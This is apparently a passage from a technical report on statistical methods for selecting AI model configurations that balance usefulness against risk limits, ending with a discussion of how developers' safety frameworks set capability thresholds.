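Simulation researchers call the second target constrained ranking and selection. *Indifference-Zone Relaxation Procedures for Finding Feasible Systems* (2025) describes it as choosing the best system on a primary measure among those that satisfy limits on the others. Established procedures with a guaranteed confidence level usually first remove systems that clearly break a limit, then compare the rest.

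The first stage may spend runs checking a configuration's risk when the result doesn't affect the final choice. D's risk is 0.01 above the limit, and confirming that at one-sided 95% confidence takes about 2,900 risk runs. But D is also less useful than C, and confirming that takes about 730 usefulness runs on each. Once C is found to be within the limit, D can be ruled out on usefulness alone. At the earlier prices of $50 per risk run and two cents per usefulness run, this costs about $30 instead of $143,000.

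By the same reasoning, the evaluator can test efficiently by first ranking the configurations by usefulness, using runs that take little compute. The evaluator then checks risk, starting with the most useful configuration, and stops at the first one that passes. E comes first, and about 30 risk runs are enough to rule it out. C comes next and needs about 2,400. A, B, D and F would need risk runs only if C failed.

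Kone and colleagues apply a similar idea to constrained Pareto identification, where the goal is the Pareto set of the permitted configurations. They also require a reason for every rejection: the candidate either breaks a limit or is dominated by a permitted one. If both are true, either reason will do, and their algorithm, e-cAPE, looks for the one that is easier to prove. In each round it does the following:

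1. Find the configuration whose status is least certain.
2. Among the rivals that it hasn't ruled out as over the limit, find the one closest to dominating that configuration.
3. Run both.
4. Stop when every member of the estimated set is confirmed and every other configuration has a confirmed reason for rejection.

The number of runs needed to prove a difference grows with one over the squared margin. D is 0.01 from the limit and C dominates it by 0.02, so proving dominance takes about a quarter as many runs by this measure. If D's risk were 0.111, proving that it exceeds the limit would take about 267,000 risk runs, while showing that it is riskier than C would take about 4,200 on each. As D's risk approaches the limit, the number of runs needed grows without bound for the two-stage approach but not for e-cAPE.

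C, however, belongs in the answer, so the evaluator has to prove both that it is permitted and that no permitted configuration dominates it.

Kone and colleagues compared e-cAPE with a two-stage method and with equal allocation, which used e-cAPE's stopping rule. On three artificial problems with three measures, the average numbers of samples over 500 trials were:

| Shape of the permitted region | e-cAPE | Two stages | Equal allocation |
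|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex (a limit on the total) | 2,679 | 4,886 | 12,156 |
| Cube (a range for each measure) | 19,034 | 59,841 | 56,184 |
| Ordered (each measure at least as high as the one before) | 4,313 | 7,183 | 11,895 |

The cube is the most similar to a set of separate safety limits, and there the two-stage method did slightly worse than equal allocation.

They also simulated a trial of secukinumab, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, with four doses and a placebo. A dose had to be at least 40% effective and at least 40% non-toxic. The 75 mg dose was close to a limit but worse than the 150 mg dose, so the two doses resembled D and C. The two-stage method had to determine whether the 75 mg dose was permitted. e-cAPE could reject it as dominated, and needed fewer samples overall. All the methods in these experiments used slightly narrower confidence intervals than the theory requires,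 but errors were negligible.

### Screening with the runs already made

*One-Shot Screening of Simulated Systems for Acceptability* (Zhao and Eckman, 2026) gives a general method for ruling out configurations using results an evaluator already has. The evaluator defines "acceptable", for example as belonging to the Pareto set or as being the best under a limit. The method keeps a configuration if it would be acceptable under some set of true scores consistent with the data. If the joint confidence region for all the scores has 95% coverage, the method keeps every acceptable configuration with at least 95% probability.

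In the simplest version, each score has its own interval. To find the Pareto set, the method drops a configuration only if its most favourable plausible scores are worse than some rival's least favourable ones. To find the best configuration under a risk limit, it drops any whose lowest plausible risk is above the limit, and any that is certain to be less useful than a rival that is certain to meet the limit.

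The running example has 12 scores, so each interval must extend about 2.86 standard errors on either side to give 95% confidence overall. Suppose there are 200 runs of each test on each configuration, and the observed rates equal the true ones. Screening for the Pareto set then removes no configurations. Even F survives, because it might be more useful than C and safer than E. Removing F takes about 2,000 runs of each test on each configuration, and removing D takes about 8,000.

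Screening the same data with the limit of 0.11 works much better. The lowest plausible risk is 0.16 for E and 0.21 for F, so the limit eliminates both and leaves A, B, C and D. For a first safety screening, even a rough limit can remove the most dangerous candidates long before the evaluator can identify the Pareto set.

Zhao and Eckman's experiment shows the same contrast on a larger scale. They simulated 1,001 designs for allocating waiting space in a queueing network, 50 times each, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. With a limit on waiting time, the three versions of their method kept between 51 and 58 designs on average, always including the best permitted design. A bootstrap method kept 12 but included the best design in only 9.5% of repetitions. When the target was the Pareto set, which had 72 members, their method kept about 740 designs. A more powerful test kept 677 but took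 far longer to compute. The difference is partly because there was only one best design under the limit, while many designs were close to the Pareto frontier.

### Giving risk a weight

A weighted score uses all the information about both measures and always gives a ranking. It also shows how much a wrong choice would matter. With w = 0.5, E scores 0.655 and C scores 0.650, and telling them apart takes about 49,000 pairs of runs on each. But choosing the wrong one would lower the score by only 0.005, so the evaluator can stop much earlier.

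Weighting risk against usefulness turns the problem into ordinary ranking and selection on one measure. *A Multiple Attribute Utility Theory Approach to Ranking and Selection* combined six performance measures of a land seismic survey, including duration and cost, into a single utility score. It then selected the best configuration with an indifference-zone procedure and tested the result's robustness with a sensitivity analysis.

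Prices affect the allocation more here than they did for the Pareto set. Errors in the two tests add up in a weighted score, so an evaluator can partly make up for an imprecise risk estimate with a very precise usefulness estimate. The most precise score for a given cost comes from

risk runs / usefulness runs = w × (σ_r / σ_u) × √(c_u / c_r)

where σ is the standard deviation of one run, c is its price, and the subscripts stand for risk and usefulness. For C with w = 1, the ratio is 0.65 if the prices are equal. At $50 and two cents, it is one risk run for every 76 usefulness runs. The weight also multiplies any systematic error in the risk test.

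The third objection is that a weight hides a value judgement. A reader who sees only that C scored 0.60 and E scored 0.53 may take C's win as a technical finding, although E would have won with w = 0.5. Lee and colleagues avoided weights because the winner depends on them.

But every choice of a single configuration involves such a judgement. Anyone who picks C over both B and E is acting as if w were between 0.53 and 2, even if they never state a weight. Using the limit of 0.11 also involves a judgement, because B then gets no credit for being safer than C. If a weight is published, critics can at least dispute a specific number.

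The evaluator can make the judgement visible by reporting the weights at which the winner changes. These weights are also estimates and can be imprecise. With 200 runs of each test on each configuration, the standard error is about 0.3 for the switch from E to C at a weight of 0.53, and about 1.8 for the switch from C to B at a weight of 2.

A weighted score can also miss members of the Pareto set. In the running example, each of the four members has the highest score for some weight. If C's usefulness were 0.65, it would still be undominated, but it would never have the highest score, because B would beat it for any w above 0.75 and E would beat it for any w below 0.87. C would still be the best choice under the risk limit of 0.11.

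### When preferences are partly known

A developer may be unable to name one weight but confident that it lies in some range. One configuration then dominates another if it scores higher at every weight in the range. Because the score changes in a straight line as w changes, checking the two ends is enough. For w between 1 and 2.5, the scores are:

| Configuration | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 2.5 |
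|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| E | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| F | 0.34 | −0.11 |

At both ends of the range, B beats A and C beats D, E and F, so only B and C remain. The ordinary Pareto set corresponds to letting the weight range from zero to infinity, and the weighted score corresponds to a single weight. *Selective Ensemble Based on Preference-Directed Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) treats both as special cases of this approach, though its algorithm is designed to limit losses during sampling rather than to identify the set.

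Narrowing the range makes some comparisons easier and others harder. Showing that C beats D at both ends takes about 550 pairs of runs on each configuration at one-sided 95% confidence, while comparing them on risk alone takes about 1,300 risk runs on each. But B is only 0.02 ahead of C at w = 2.5, and confirming that lead takes about 9,200 pairs on each. The developer could save most of those runs by accepting both B and C as candidates without proving that both belong.

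With more measures, the range of weights becomes a preference cone. *FraPPE* (Das, Shukla and Basu, 2025) gives an efficient way to calculate the best allocation for any such cone at a stated confidence. In experiments on artificial data and a Covid-19 booster trial, the method needed roughly a fifth to a sixth as many samples as competing methods.

Another option is to assign probabilities to the possible preferences. *Guessing preferences* (2011) considers an analyst who has to divide the simulation budget without knowing the decision-maker's utility function. Shah, Astudillo and Frazier, in *Multi-Attribute Optimization Under Preference Uncertainty*, study design choices when that function is only partly estimated. If w is equally likely to be 1 or 2.5 and the evaluator has to choose immediately, only the average of 1.75 matters, and C beats B by 0.525 to 0.515. If the developer will reveal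 w later, keeping both B and C is better.

### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

The safety frameworks that leading AI developers used in 2025 work more like a limit on risk than a weight. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical, for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels and includes tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of that period linked capability thresholds to stricter security and deployment standards.

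These thresholds differ from the limit of 0.11 in two ways. First, they describe dangerous abilities in words, so evaluators have to judge which test results would count as crossing one. A statistical guarantee about a success rate covers only part of that judgement.

Second, crossing a threshold usually leads to more safeguards and does not in itself rule out release. The threshold applies to what the underlying model can do, while the limit in the running example applies to a finished configuration, including its safeguards. Anthropic released one model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shows that a developer can also give different users different levels of access. A single limit can't represent this.

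The frameworks also have to account for uncertain results. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 standard because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, though it had not established that it had. Similarly, a developer can compare the risk limit with the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the observed score. If the observed rates after 200 risk runs match the true rates, the one-sided upper confidence bound is 0.088 for B and 0.135 for C, so B passes and C does not. A developer who prefers C would have to pay for about 2,200 more risk runs, or $110,000 at $50 each, for an even chance of being allowed to deploy it.
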